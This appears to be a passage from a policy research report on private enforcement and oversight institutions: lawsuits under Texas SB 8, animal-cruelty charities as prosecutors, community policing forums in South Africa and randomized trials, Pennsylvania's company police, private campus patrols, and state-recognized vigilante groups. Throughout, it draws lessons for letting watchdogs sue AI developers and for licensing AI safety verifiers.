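One doctor, Alan Braid, announced that he had broken the law so that courts could test it. The people who sued him included a disbarred Arkansas lawyer who said he wanted the $10,000 if it was available. In December 2022, a Texas judge dismissed one of the suits, ruling that the plaintiff lacked standing because he had no connection to the abortion. By then, the threat of lawsuits had deterred abortion providers for more than a year.

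SB 8 shows that fear of lawsuits can change behaviour even when no lawsuit succeeds. But its targets were clinics and individual doctors, who could not take much risk. For a frontier developer, the penalty's effect would depend on whether a court counted unsafe models or affected users. A penalty of $10,000 per model would be trivial, but at $10,000 per user, a breach that affected a million people would cost $10 billion, and developers might delay harmless products to avoid that risk. Officials would also have no way to drop a foolish case or direct plaintiffs to the most serious dangers.

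### Charities that arrested and prosecuted

Animal-protection societies have had enforcement powers beyond filing lawsuits. New York's legislature gave such powers to the American Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals (ASPCA) soon after Henry Bergh founded it in 1866. For almost 150 years, ASPCA agents paid by donors investigated cruelty in New York City and made arrests.

The ASPCA handed this work to the city's police at the end of 2013. It had fewer than 20 agents for more than eight million people, while the police had about 34,000 officers and patrolled every neighbourhood day and night. The charity kept the work that suited it, such as treating the animals and providing forensic evidence. It later reported that cruelty arrests more than doubled in the first year. Arrests don't measure cruelty, but the rise suggests the charity's small team had been missing many cases.

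The ASPCA fared much worse as a plaintiff outside New York. With other groups, it sued the owner of the Ringling Bros. circus under the Endangered Species Act over its treatment of elephants. Their standing depended on a former circus worker, Tom Rider, who said the elephants' suffering had injured him emotionally. In 2009, after nine years of litigation, a judge found that the groups and their lawyers had paid Rider at least $190,000, called him "essentially a paid plaintiff", and dismissed the case. The circus's owner had already filed a racketeering suit against the groups in 2007, and the ASPCA paid $9.3 million to settle it in 2012.

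For decades, England's Royal Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals (RSPCA) brought most of the country's animal-cruelty prosecutions, and it won well over 90% of them. It never had police powers and relied on the general right of any person in England and Wales to bring a criminal case.

The charity drew criticism when it took on fox hunting. In 2012 it prosecuted the Heythrop Hunt, which the prime minister, David Cameron, had once ridden with. The defendants pleaded guilty and paid £6,800 in fines, but the case cost the RSPCA almost £327,000, a sum the judge called "quite staggering". Newspapers and members of Parliament accused the charity of using donors' money for a political campaign. The convictions were sound, but the choice of target damaged the RSPCA's reputation for fairness.

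In 2016 a parliamentary committee recommended that the RSPCA stop acting as prosecutor of first resort where a public body could prosecute instead. In 2021 the charity said it wanted to hand its cases to the Crown Prosecution Service, the state's prosecutors, and concentrate on investigation and prevention. Years later it was still prosecuting. New York's police had taken over the ASPCA's work within months, but in England no public body was ready to take over the RSPCA's cases.

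### Designing a right to sue AI developers

A right to sue developers for violating their safety frameworks would work best for violations that outsiders can detect from public documents. Clean Water Act plaintiffs rely on regular, standardized reports that companies must file. Frameworks published under SB 53 can serve a similar purpose when they are precise enough to check, as OpenAI's promise to publish risk tiers was. But a watchdog could not discover that a developer had secretly failed to monitor the AI agents it uses internally unless an auditor or employee revealed it.

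Enforcing companies' own promises also gives them a reason to promise less. Midas would have had almost no grounds for its complaint against a developer that had promised only to "consider relevant risks." Legislators would therefore need to set the minimum contents of a framework before letting private groups sue over it. The groups seem to put binding rules first. In September, twenty organizations, including Public Citizen and Encode, sent the Senate a letter asking for government-set standards and mandatory independent audits, but they did not ask for a private right to sue (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026).

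Watchdogs would still choose their own targets. A group may prefer to sue a famous company over a more dangerous one, because famous defendants attract press and donations. Requiring watchdogs to notify a regulator sixty days before suing would help somewhat, since the regulator could take over serious cases. Letting the regulator dismiss weak cases, as the Justice Department can in qui tam suits, would help more, although a regulator close to the industry could abuse that power.

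Funding creates a different problem for AI watchdog groups than it did for animal charities, because a developer's competitor can be a donor. Musk's rivalry with OpenAI made it reasonable to ask who funded such groups, even where the suspicion was wrong. A law could require plaintiffs to tell the judge in confidence who paid for the case. The judge would then know if a rival was involved, and the defendant would not get a list of the group's contacts.

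A small group facing years of legal bills may also accept too weak a settlement, perhaps just its legal costs and a vague promise. Public officials do this too, as South Carolina did with Laidlaw. Since a settlement can block later suits over the same breach, a judge or regulator should review its terms and publish them.

Deterrence depends mostly on the size of the penalty. Paying $1 million is cheaper for a frontier developer than delaying a major release, whoever brings the case. Court orders may be more effective. In September, Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and the company then said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The motion is still pending, and OpenAI had other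 reasons to pause after the summer's attacks.

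## Did community policing forums make police more accountable or areas safer?

Community policing forums have mostly failed to make police answer to residents, and there is little evidence that they reduce crime. At a forum's regular meetings, residents tell the police what worries them, agree on priorities with the officers, and later ask what the officers did. In Medellín, Colombia, for example, most meetings in one programme ended with an agreement that named three main problems and what each side would do about them. Residents cannot give the officers orders, and forum members do not police the streets themselves, unlike armed neighbourhood groups in some countries.

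### South Africa's experiment

South Africa legally required community policing forums as apartheid ended, because much of the public hated the police who had enforced it. Before the first democratic elections, the Commonwealth noted that the forums' functions under the interim constitution would include promoting local accountability and monitoring how well the police worked.

The *South African Police Service Act* of 1995 gives the forums six aims. One is to make the police more transparent and accountable to the community. The other five concern partnership, communication, cooperation, better service and joint problem-solving.

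The provincial police commissioner sets up a forum at each station and must make it broadly representative of local people. The station commander is automatically a member and brings at least one other officer. Members elect a chair and are unpaid. The Act's chapter on forums gives them no budget, no right to see police records, and no say over an officer's discipline or promotion. CSVR's *Input on Community Police Forums*, a South African research centre's comment on a draft bill, described the forums' powers as advisory and said the forums had no means of making decisions.

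The Institute for Security Studies' *Flexible community policing is vital to local safety* credits the forums with some early success in reducing hostility to the police and encouraging cooperation. Since then their record has varied widely. Many have achieved little, and some have promoted political or even criminal interests. Some station commanders see little value in community policing and leave it to junior officers.

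The oversight role faded as crime became the public's main concern. Glenn Hollands, a forum member, argued in GroundUp's *Community policing forums should be holding police accountable* that forums had turned to helping the police cope and improving their image. Many forums needed weeks to arrange a meeting with the police. His article is an opinion piece, but it cites official criteria for forums from 2023, which stressed public education and support for police campaigns. A member who helps run a police campaign will find it harder to judge that campaign impartially.

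In December 2025 the police minister gave notice of a bill that would repeal most of the Act's provisions on forums. The Civilian Secretariat for Police Service's *Explanatory Summary of the South African Police Service Amendment Bill* (2025) says new provisions would go into the law that governs the Secretariat, a civilian body that oversees the police.

### What the Khayelitsha Commission found

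The most detailed evidence on how the forums worked comes from Khayelitsha, a township in Cape Town where three-quarters of households were poor by an official measure. After civil society groups complained that police were failing to prevent and investigate crime, the provincial premier appointed a commission under Catherine O'Regan, a former Constitutional Court judge. The Khayelitsha Commission's *Towards a Safer Khayelitsha* (2014) concluded that relations between residents and police had broken down, and that the forums had done little to improve them.

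A survey of just over 1,800 residents found that slightly under half had heard of the forums, and fewer than a fifth of those had ever been involved with one. About 90% of the people who had dealt with a forum found it helpful, but this group made up less than a tenth of the sample, and people who expected a forum to be useful were probably more likely to approach one.

Forums struggled to find office space and pay for basic administration, and many members were unemployed. The province had traditionally given each forum 1,000 to 2,000 rand a year. A new scheme offered up to 30,000 rand, then a little under $3,000, to forums that carried out approved projects. Hanif Loonat, a former chair of the provincial police board, worried that some of the scheme's tasks would turn forums into "the police of the police". He didn't think that was their job, although the Act lists accountability among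 their aims.

**Party control.** Political parties competed over the forums from early on. Two years after the forums began, CSVR's *The State of Community Police Forums (CPFs) and Their Challenges* reported that a women's group in the Vaal area had no representative on a central forum that parties dominated. In Khayelitsha, one witness said police hesitated to oppose a party-dominated forum because they feared political retaliation. Such influence over the police serves the party more than the public. The Khayelitsha Commission found that some groups tried to keep members of rival organizations out, while others wanted to control who could join any civic body in the area.

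Minutes from the forum at Site B, one of Khayelitsha's three police stations, repeatedly recorded absent members and irregular meetings. The Social Justice Coalition, a campaign group, stopped attending forums because it found the meetings fruitless. One of its members testified that the group believed the police had co-opted the forums and gave them too little support. The group also accepted some blame for not working harder with them, and planned to return.

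The forum at Harare station fell apart after its chair was suspended in 2010, and attempts to revive it failed. The station then went more than a year without a permanent commander, and when one arrived in September 2012, the forum had two members. Lingelethu West's forum did better. It had the same chair from 2010, and he and the station commander both said they had a good relationship. But residents still came to the forum with complaints about unanswered phones, slow responses and disrespectful officers, so that relationship had not solved the problems people most wanted the police to fix.

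The forums also had little visible influence on police priorities. Each forum was supposed to adopt a yearly safety plan in consultation with the station commander, but the Commission asked for copies and received none. Each commander did write an annual plan for the station, and his performance assessment was based on it.

Residents who complained about officers through other channels rarely succeeded. According to police records, investigators upheld 38 of 233 complaints about the three stations from 2010 to 2012, or 16%. When an officer and a resident disagreed about the facts, investigators usually believed the officer. After a police letter in 2010, the provincial safety department had stopped investigating complaints itself and forwarded them to the police instead. The Commission said the constitution gave the province the right to investigate.

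The Commission recommended more research on whether forums worked, start-up grants for forums in poor areas, and monthly publication of each station's crime figures. GroundUp's *Seven years after the Khayelitsha Commission, policing is worse than ever* reports that residents at an online event said policing had become worse. The Social Justice Coalition hosted the event, so the speakers may not have been typical.

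### Randomized trials in six countries

The evidence from Khayelitsha cannot show whether crime would have been higher without forums. Blair, Weinstein and colleagues ran a more rigorous test of community policing in *Community policing does not build citizen trust in police or reduce crime* (2021). Working with police in six countries, they randomly assigned some areas to a locally designed programme and left others with their usual policing. The programmes used some combination of public meetings, foot patrols, hotlines, and problem-oriented policing, in which officers try to deal with particular concerns raised by residents.

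About nine million people lived in the areas with the programmes. Afterwards the researchers surveyed 18,382 residents and 874 officers and collected police crime records. They had registered their methods in advance, so they could not choose the analysis that gave the most striking result.

| Place | Length | Main activities | Residents who had heard of police meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Santa Catarina, Brazil | 7 months | Meetings and WhatsApp groups | 8% |
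| Medellín, Colombia | 12 months | Meetings every three months | 37% |
| Monrovia, Liberia | 11 months | Meetings, foot patrols, watch groups | 41% |
| Two districts of Punjab, Pakistan | 6 months | Monthly meetings, problem-solving | 5% |
| Sorsogon, Philippines | 17 months | Foot patrols with informal talks, then problem-solving | 25% |
| Rural Uganda | 13 months | Meetings, home visits, night patrols, watch teams | 45% |

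The programmes had no detectable effect on any of the main outcomes in any of the six countries. Residents were victims of crime about as often as people in the comparison areas. They felt no safer and trusted the police no more, and they were no more likely to report crimes or pass on tips. Police abuse did not change either.

The combined results are precise enough to rule out all but a very small benefit. In the survey data, any fall in crime was probably smaller than 0.08 standard deviations, a measure of how much crime normally varies. In earlier trials, mostly in rich countries, problem-oriented policing typically reduced crime by about 0.25 standard deviations, about three times that limit.

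Opinions of the police's intentions improved among people in the Liberian and Pakistani programmes, and people in Medellín came to see the police as more capable. But these changes did not lead residents to report more crimes, and crime did not fall.

### Was the programme too weak to test?

One objection is that the police never fully delivered what they had promised. Across the six countries, foot patrols barely increased. In Brazil, the police skipped meetings they were supposed to hold in 11 places. In Pakistan, they followed up on fewer than a quarter of the problems the forums selected.

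Blair and colleagues acknowledge this and offer three explanations, based on interviews, meeting transcripts and the research teams' own experience.

First, senior officers prioritised other work. Philippine commanders told their officers that murder, drugs and a local insurgency came before the neighbourhood problems that residents usually raised. In Pakistan, the law prevented police from responding to many common complaints, including domestic abuse and harassment. A community officer there said that when he took residents' problems to the head of his station, "he ignores them and gives us other tasks to do".

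Officers also changed posts too often. In Pakistan, they moved every month on average. In the Philippines, the researchers' main partner in the provincial police was promoted and left within weeks of the start, and only 54% of officers were still in the same post after 11 months. New arrivals often missed the training and had little time to get to know residents.

Finally, the police could not afford to act on much of what they heard. Only a tenth of the Ugandan stations received a monthly fuel allowance, and the average station had one motorbike. Liberia had about $4 million a year nationwide for all police costs other than salaries.

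These explanations are plausible, but the trials did not test them. The researchers did not, for example, give some stations extra fuel to see whether crime fell there. The trials also lasted only 6 to 17 months, so they cannot show whether a well-funded programme would work over several years.

Still, poor delivery matters to a government deciding whether to set up forums. The police in these trials had volunteered, their leaders were committed at the start, and researchers were watching. Blair and colleagues had expected them to comply better than police would in ordinary practice. A government that legally requires forums at every station, including those whose commanders don't want them, should probably expect worse delivery.

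The trials also tested whole packages of community policing methods, so they provide less evidence about forums alone. Blair and colleagues reviewed 43 earlier randomized trials of such methods and found none that had measured how public meetings affected crime or police accountability. Because the newer trials surveyed residents in general, they could have missed benefits to the few who attended meetings, like the satisfied minority in Khayelitsha.

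### Why Chicago did better

The best-known favourable case is Chicago, which began its Alternative Policing Strategy in five of its 25 police districts in 1993 before extending it to the rest. Because of this staged start, a team led by the political scientist Wesley Skogan could compare the first districts with similar areas that did not yet have the programme. The team reported better neighbourhood conditions, closer relations with the police, more community involvement and greater satisfaction with public services.

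This evidence is weaker than evidence from a randomized trial, because officials chose where to start and the first districts may have differed from the others in ways the researchers could not measure. But the results were good enough to help spread community policing across the United States.

Five years into Chicago's programme, 60% of residents had heard of it, compared with 45% in rural Uganda who had heard of theirs after about a year. Attendance at meetings was broadly similar in Chicago and the six-country trials, so Chicago did not reach vastly more people.

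The bigger difference was what happened after a meeting. Chicago's programme ran for years, and when residents complained about problems that were not strictly police work, such as an abandoned building or a broken street light, officers could get help from the responsible city department. Philippine officers also referred problems to other agencies, but everyone knew those agencies could do little.

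Chicago mostly succeeded in improving service, however, and did not give residents control over police misconduct. In 2017 the US Justice Department found a pattern of unlawful force by the city's officers.

### Information, money and sanctions

A forum without its own information, money or sanctions depends on the police it is supposed to watch. Residents can tell a forum that nobody answers the station's phone, but to show how often this happens, the forum needs the station's call records, which the commander can decline to provide. METR similarly had to ask OpenAI for each dataset, but it could test whether the data were complete. Even a forum that proved its case would have to rely on the commander, or his superiors, to fix the problem.

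This dependence also discourages criticism. A commander who dislikes a forum's questions can send a junior officer to the next meeting or delay it for weeks, so members who want to achieve anything have a good reason to stay on friendly terms with him.

Some proposals would reduce the dependence without letting residents command officers. A 2012 Western Cape bill, according to Bruce, provided for forums to inspect police stations, which would have given the forums their own information. The police scorecard for stations did not measure residents' satisfaction, so a commander could ignore the public and still score well. The Khayelitsha Commission recommended adding this measure, which would give residents some influence over the commander's career.

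Giving the forums more power would be riskier where parties control them. At Site B, for example, a party that dominated the forum could have used inspections to pressure the commander. A satisfaction survey of randomly chosen residents would be much harder for a party to control.

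## What happens when private guards are given police powers?

Private guards with police powers can reduce crime, but they mostly police what their client wants policed. In Philadelphia, a university's police force appears to have cut crime in the streets it patrols by 43–73%. Between 1866 and 1931, Pennsylvania coal companies used guards with similar powers to intimidate miners and break strikes.

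### Ordinary guards and sworn guards

Most security guards have roughly the same power to make arrests as any other citizen. In most American states, a guard may arrest someone who commits a misdemeanor (a minor crime) in front of her, or someone she has good reason to believe committed a felony (a serious crime), according to *The Private Police* (Sklansky 1999). If no felony took place, the person she arrested can sue her for false arrest, whereas a police officer who made the same mistake would not be liable. Officers can also carry out arrest warrants, which guards generally cannot. Most states do let store detectives briefly hold suspected shoplifters.

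A sworn guard works for a private employer but holds a public commission that gives her some or all of the powers of a police officer. Schneier's *Private Police Forces* describes FedEx's police in Tennessee, who could request search warrants and make arrests. At Starrett City, a complex of 46 apartment towers in Brooklyn, the landlord employed a force of 59 with full police powers. In a 1980s survey, about 60% of its patrol officers said that every day they followed people who looked suspicious and asked people to identify themselves.

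The employer usually asks a public official to commission its guards. At Glen Echo, a Maryland amusement park that excluded Black customers, the managers had a guard from a detective agency sworn in as a special deputy sheriff. State law gave him the same authority as a regular deputy within the area of his appointment. He wore the agency's uniform and a sheriff's badge. In 1960, on the managers' instructions, he arrested five Black students who had tried to ride the carousel and refused to leave. The US Supreme Court overturned the students' convictions in 1964 because the guard had used the state's authority to enforce the park's racial policy.

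### Pennsylvania's Coal and Iron Police

The longest American experiment with sworn company guards began in 1865, when Pennsylvania allowed railroads to have their own police. A year later it extended the law to coal and iron companies. The state's attorney general described the procedure in a legal opinion, Woodruff (1926), in *Coal & Iron Police*:

1. The company proposed men to the governor.
2. The governor appointed them and issued their commissions.
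3. Each man took the oath that the state constitution required of public officers.
4. He recorded his oath and commission in every county where the company had mines and wanted him to work.

Once commissioned, a company guard had the powers of a Philadelphia policeman in the counties his commission covered. According to ExplorePAHistory's *Pennsylvania State Police*, the state charged one dollar for a commission. The company commanded the guard and paid his wages.

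Unlike the railroad law, the 1866 law let the governor refuse any appointment and revoke any commission at any time. In Woodruff's reading, legislators feared that police "chosen and paid by large coal companies" could become a means of grave oppression. He advised the governor that the law allowed him to turn away a single man or dismiss a company's entire force. But it did not require a governor to do either, however badly the guards behaved.

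By 1900 the companies employed about 5,000 of these police, according to the Samuel Gompers Papers, a documentary history project on the American labor movement. They guarded mines and managers' homes, but they also broke up strikes and evicted miners' families. ExplorePAHistory blames newly deputized Coal and Iron Police for the Lattimer massacre of 1897, in which about 150 armed men fired on a march of 400 unarmed miners and killed 19 of them. During a long hard-coal strike in 1902, the companies hired toughs from Philadelphia and other cities, some of whom used their badges to harass and beat strikers.

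President Theodore Roosevelt appointed a commission to settle that strike. In findings that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reprinted in *Collective Bargaining in Anthracite Coal Industry*, the commission described most of the company police as men of good character but concluded that their presence was "an irritant" that had caused many of the disturbances. Although the law authorized them, they were "really the employees of the coal companies", so strikers did not respect them as officers. If the commission was right, hiring better men would not have solved the problem. It recommended a regular police force that the county or state would appoint and pay.

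### A public force that also broke strikes

Pennsylvania created a state police force in 1905 but let the companies keep theirs. It placed three of the first four troops in the coal region. History Matters, a teaching website, says that during a 1910 strike at Bethlehem Steel the new force favoured management as much as the company police did and was even more brutal. In a coal strike that began the same year, the state police worked alongside the company police over the objections of the elected sheriff. They took part in four incidents in which unarmed miners died. A commission on industrial relations reported in 1915 that the state force was extremely efficient at crushing strikes but did not prevent violence.

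Paying police with public money did not make them impartial while the officials in charge sided with employers, but it did make it easier to change how the force was used. In the 1930s two governors who sympathized with labour, Gifford Pinchot and George Earle, refused to use the state police to help local sheriffs break strikes. A governor could take away a company guard's police powers, but the company still gave the guard daily orders.

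### Sixty-five years to abolition

Pinchot had first tried to restrain the company police in 1923, after another violent coal strike. An inquiry he set up documented guards clubbing women and children. He recalled or refused more than 3,600 commissions, but he could not persuade the legislature to abolish the system.

The death of a miner, John Barkoski, in February 1929 turned much of the public against the system. Two policemen employed by the Pittsburgh Coal Company seized him at his mother-in-law's house and held him at their barracks for more than four hours. He died in hospital soon afterwards. Butler (1929) reported the trial for *The Nation* in *Coal and Iron Justice*. The company's doctor testified that he had seen the officers' lieutenant beat Barkoski with a strap and twist his broken nose while he lay semiconscious. A former company policeman said the lieutenant had also beaten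 him with a poker until it bent. The defence claimed that Barkoski had stabbed one of the officers and was injured in the struggle. A jury acquitted all three men of murder, and the judge called the jurors incompetent. A second trial, for manslaughter, ended in convictions.

Legislators considered two reform bills that spring. The stronger one would have confined company police to company property, except when they guarded payrolls, and required them to bring every prisoner before a magistrate. According to Butler, coal operators quietly worked to defeat it once public attention faded. Newspapers and churches revived it, and both bills passed, but Governor John Fisher signed the weaker one. That law renamed the company police the Industrial Police and required three citizens to endorse each candidate, but all three could be coal company officials.

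After Pinchot returned to office, he revoked every remaining commission on 30 June 1931, according to the local history *Coal and Iron Police*. The 1866 law had already given every governor the power to do this. The legislature later repealed the law.

### Evidence that private patrols reduce crime

The best evidence in favour of private policing comes from the University of Pennsylvania, which employs about 100 officers with powers of arrest. They patrol the campus and part of the surrounding neighbourhood, in addition to the city's police. The university's patrols stop at an unmarked boundary, so blocks just inside it should resemble blocks just outside in most ways except the number of police. If crime is sharply lower just inside the boundary, the extra officers are the likely cause.

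MacDonald, Klick and Grunwald (2012) used this boundary to estimate that the university's patrols reduced crime in the neighbourhood by 45–60%. A later version, *The Effect of Private Police on Crime*, put the reduction in adjacent city blocks at 43–73%. *Neighborhood*, a summary of the study by the policing research centre CEBCP, rates the method as rigorous.

The university achieved this with a lot of officers. Offsetting Behaviour's *police benefits* (2015), a blog post, quotes the researchers' estimate that police presence was about 200% higher inside the zone. Adding ordinary public police also reduces crime. Marginal Revolution's *Police, Crime and the Usefulness of Economics* (2012) estimates that 10% more police typically reduces property crime by 3–4% and violent crime by 4–5%. MacDonald and colleagues consider their results similar to earlier estimates. Their study therefore supports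 paying for more police, but it does not show that a private employer runs them better than a city would.

A comparison across a boundary can also exaggerate the benefit of patrols if criminals move to the other side. Suppose two neighbouring areas each have 100 crimes a year, and patrols in one drive 20 crimes into the other. The patrolled area now has 80 crimes and its neighbour 120, so the patrolled area appears to have a third less crime, although the total has not changed. It is impossible to tell from the size of the gap at Penn's boundary how much crime moved. Any such shift may matter little to the university, but it would leave people across the boundary with more crime.

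When the University of Chicago's private police expanded their territory, crime in the new area did not change in the short term. Yet a comparison of areas on either side of the patrol boundary found much less crime on the patrolled side, especially violent crime. One explanation is that the effect takes time to build up.

Guards without police powers, by contrast, may not reduce crime for long. Klick (2018), a paper by one of the Penn researchers and his colleagues, examined patrols whose guards observed and reported but did little more than an ordinary resident could. It compared changes in crime from 2007 to 2016 in the patrolled area with changes in similar places. Crime fell at first, but the benefit disappeared within six months, presumably because criminals learned that the guards would not do much. The paper suggests that private patrols may need weapons and arrest powers to deter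 crime as police do. That is plausible, but the Penn force may also have differed from these patrols in size, training and cooperation with the city, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of arrest powers.

Studies of business improvement districts have also found that private security made areas safer. In these districts, commercial property owners agree to pay an extra tax for local services, and those who voted against it must pay too. Sklansky reported that the United States had more than 1,000 of these districts in the 1990s and that they spent about a fifth of their budgets on security. But at New York's oldest and largest district, around Grand Central Station, some "outreach" workers reportedly kept homeless people away by attacking them and destroying their belongings.

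### Who checks the guards?

American states have traditionally required little of people who want to be security guards. Joh (2004), in *The Paradox of Private Policing*, found that seven states had no laws regulating guards in 1998. A union survey in 2003 found only seven states that required at least eight hours of training before a guard started work. Most licensing laws focused on screening out applicants with criminal records, but some former felons still got through. None appeared to set standards for how guards should treat people.

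The public also has less right to information about private guards than about police. In the 1990s, security staff at Disney World in Florida chased a car at high speed, and a young man, Rob Sipkema, died in the resulting crash. His parents sued under the state's public records law for the manual the guards followed. The courts refused to order its release, and one judge wrote that Disney's staff provided "night watchman" services, not law enforcement.

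Constitutional limits on searches and questioning generally do not bind ordinary private guards. A store detective, for example, can question a suspected thief without warning her that she may stay silent, and prosecutors can use the suspect's answers. Courts usually do apply these limits to guards whom the state has deputized, so guards who gain police powers also take on some legal duties.

The main legal check on most other guards is the threat of a lawsuit for assault, trespass or false imprisonment. The public learns little from these lawsuits, because companies can settle them privately. Sklansky could find no reported judgment, verdict or settlement involving either of the two largest residential patrol companies in Southern California, which together had more than 500 guards on patrol. He took this as a sign of the industry's secrecy.

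Direct evidence of misconduct is old and scarce. The Vera Institute of Justice's *The Public Accountability of Private Police* calls writing on private policing "remarkably uninformed by empirical data". In a 1982 survey of 194 police officers in one Maryland county and one Oregon county, half said they had personally dealt with guards who exceeded their authority. The most common problems were improper arrests, stops and searches, and excessive force. Police may judge private competitors harshly, but they also see incidents that never reach a court.

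South Africa has more private guards per police officer than the United States does. It licenses firms and guards through one national body, the Private Security Industry Regulatory Authority, which relies on fees from the industry. A single register makes it easier to bar a guard nationwide after serious misconduct. In the United States, a guard who loses a licence in one state could look for work in another that requires none.

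### The client decides what counts as a problem

Joh argues that the most important feature of private policing is that the client sets its aims. Police officers are supposed to enforce the criminal law, although in practice they choose which offences to pursue. A private force tries to prevent whatever costs its client money, which may include accidents and mistakes as well as crimes. It may ignore an offence that would be expensive to prosecute, or punish someone without a trial by banning or firing them.

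By 1870, apart from a night patrol in Chicago, the Pinkerton agency's detectives only spied on its clients' employees, according to Sklansky. Railroads and other large companies could afford the agency's fees, and they wanted to know which workers were stealing and, later, who was organizing a union. The agency was famous for chasing criminals, partly because its founder published 15 books celebrating those cases.

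This helps explain why sworn guards did well at Penn and badly in the coalfields. The university and its neighbours both wanted fewer robberies, so officers who served their employer also served most residents. Coal companies wanted to defeat strikes, and the miners had no say over the men who policed them.

An AI developer that hires its own verifier would differ from either, because it would be both the client and the party under inspection. Unlike the university, which wants its officers to find burglars, the developer may not want its verifier to find faults.

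The FRONTIER Act's licensing resembles Pennsylvania's, but the bill is stricter than the 1866 law in one respect. Pennsylvania's governor could choose whether to revoke a commission, while the Under Secretary of Commerce would have to revoke the licence of a verifier that seriously failed in its duties. This requirement would apply only if the Under Secretary looked for such failures and was willing to find them.

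## What happened when governments made vigilante groups official?

Governments that made vigilante groups official usually gained fighters who knew the area. But most failed to prevent serious abuses, and none prepared well for when they would no longer need the group. Peru came closest to success. Its peasant patrols helped drive insurgents out of much of the Andean countryside, although some also killed innocent people.

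Vigilantes are private people who use or threaten force against suspected criminals or enemies without legal authority. When a state registers, arms or pays such a group, the members gain some authority but often keep their old leaders and grudges.

### Why governments recruit them

Regular troops often come from elsewhere and struggle to tell rebels from civilians. Carey and Mitchell (2016) point out that local militias often know better who the insurgents are, and that governments can mobilize them faster than they can mobilize soldiers or police.

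They are also cheap. Officials in Chhattisgarh, a state in central India, calculated that they needed 70 battalions to fight Maoist rebels but had only 40. They partly filled the gap with special police officers, who earned 3,000 rupees (about $65) a month. Paying 6,500 of them for a year cost a little over $5 million.

Governments may also want someone else to blame. If a militia burns a village, officials can say they did not order it and could not have stopped it. Official recognition weakens this excuse, because a licence or a payroll proves the militia's connection to the government.

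### Four groups compared

Peru's patrols fought Shining Path, a Maoist guerrilla movement. In Colombia, ranchers and farmers formed associations called Convivir against left-wing guerrillas. Chhattisgarh's special police officers fought Maoists known as Naxalites, and Nigeria's Civilian Joint Task Force fought the jihadist group Boko Haram.

| | Peru | Colombia | Chhattisgarh | Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
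| Legal status | A 1991 decree recognized existing patrols | Licensed security services under a 1994 decree | Temporary police officers | No national law; Borno State trained and paid some members |
| Tasks | Guard villages, patrol with the army | Inform the army, protect members and property | Guide troops, identify rebels, fight | Identify suspects, run checkpoints, fight |
| Supervision | Village assemblies and the army | A licensing office under the defence ministry | District police chiefs | Army and state government, loosely |
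| Results | Shining Path lost much of the countryside | Paramilitaries gained ground from guerrillas | Rebels retaliated and the war continued | Boko Haram lost its hold on Maiduguri |
| Abuses | Killings of suspects, raids on neighbours | Murders, links to paramilitaries | Killings, arson, underage recruits | Killings, extortion, underage recruits |
| How it ended | Many patrols faded away; others survive | A court took away their heavy weapons; some joined paramilitaries | A court banned their use; the state rehired many | Still active a decade later |

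### Peru's peasant patrols

Peasants in northern Peru formed patrols in the 1970s to catch cattle thieves, and these patrols answered to village assemblies. The patrols that fought Shining Path mostly arose farther south, in and around Ayacucho, where the guerrillas began their war in 1980. Shining Path won some early support by punishing thieves and corrupt officials, but it also murdered village leaders and closed the markets where peasants sold their crops. When villagers resisted, it took revenge. In April 1983, after peasants killed one of its local commanders, it killed 69 people in and around Lucanamarca.

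Some communities organized patrols on their own. The army forced others to form them, and treated those that refused as suspects. By the end of the 1980s, patrols were pushing Shining Path out of parts of the Apurímac valley, in some cases with money from drug traffickers. President Alberto Fujimori's government recognized the patrols in 1991 as self-defence committees, put them under military supervision and handed out thousands of shotguns.

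Peru's Truth and Reconciliation Commission estimated in 2003 that about 69,000 people died or disappeared in the conflict. It held Shining Path responsible for 54% of the deaths reported to the Commission. It credited the committees with an important part in defeating Shining Path in the countryside, but also documented committees that killed suspected rebels and attacked neighbouring communities. It judged that the line between perpetrator and victim was thinner for the committees than for any other group in the war.

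The patrols were only part of the reason Shining Path was defeated. The army began using violence more selectively in the late 1980s, and police captured the group's leader, Abimael Guzmán, in 1992. But many villages had already turned against the guerrillas by then, and those villages would have had little protection without the patrols.

### Colombia's Convivir

Colombia outlawed army-backed self-defence groups in 1989, after some had massacred civilians and worked for drug traffickers. Five years later, a decree on private security allowed the government to license new groups in dangerous areas. By 1997 there were more than 400.

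Convivir members passed information to the army, and some carried military weapons. The licensing office did little to check who they were or what they did. Salvatore Mancuso ran a licensed Convivir and later became a commander of the AUC, the country's main paramilitary alliance. In the banana region of Urabá, the American fruit company Chiquita used a Convivir to channel money to the AUC, which murdered trade unionists and peasants. As with Pennsylvania's coal police, the people who paid for protection strongly influenced who counted as an enemy.

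In November 1997 Colombia's Constitutional Court allowed the Convivir groups to continue but barred them from using military weapons. Many groups closed, while others joined the paramilitaries, bringing their knowledge of local people and, in some cases, their guns. More than 30,000 members of the AUC paramilitary coalition formally demobilized between 2003 and 2006, and some later joined new criminal groups.

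### Chhattisgarh's special police officers

The Chhattisgarh force grew out of Salwa Judum, a movement that began with popular protests against the Naxalites in June 2005. Human Rights Watch's *Being Neutral is Our Biggest Crime* (2008), based on interviews with 235 people, described it as a vigilante group with direct state support, though the authorities called it voluntary and peaceful. Salwa Judum members and government forces raided hundreds of villages together, beating and killing people and burning homes. By the end of 2007 the campaign had moved about 49,000 villagers into camps, and an estimated 65,000 people had fled to neighbouring states.

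The Naxalites also committed serious abuses, including killing suspected informers, recruiting children and attacking the camps. But Salwa Judum's violence gave them new recruits. Sanjay Potam was a schoolboy when Salwa Judum attacked villages in his area, and he hid in the forest for six months. He told Kumar (2025), in *Accused Of Extrajudicial Killings By Families of Victims*, that the Naxalites warned villagers that Salwa Judum would kill them anyway. Thirty people from his village joined the Naxalites in one day.

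Police recruited special police officers, including children, from the camps. The state later said it had removed everyone underage, but Human Rights Watch found no systematic procedure for identifying them.

### Why the Supreme Court stopped it

Three citizens, including the sociologist Nandini Sundar, sued the state of Chhattisgarh in 2007. The state replied that the officers were mainly guides, interpreters and informants, and that they carried guns for self-defence. It said the officers had stopped more than a dozen attacks on camps, and that many had volunteered because rebels had hurt their families.

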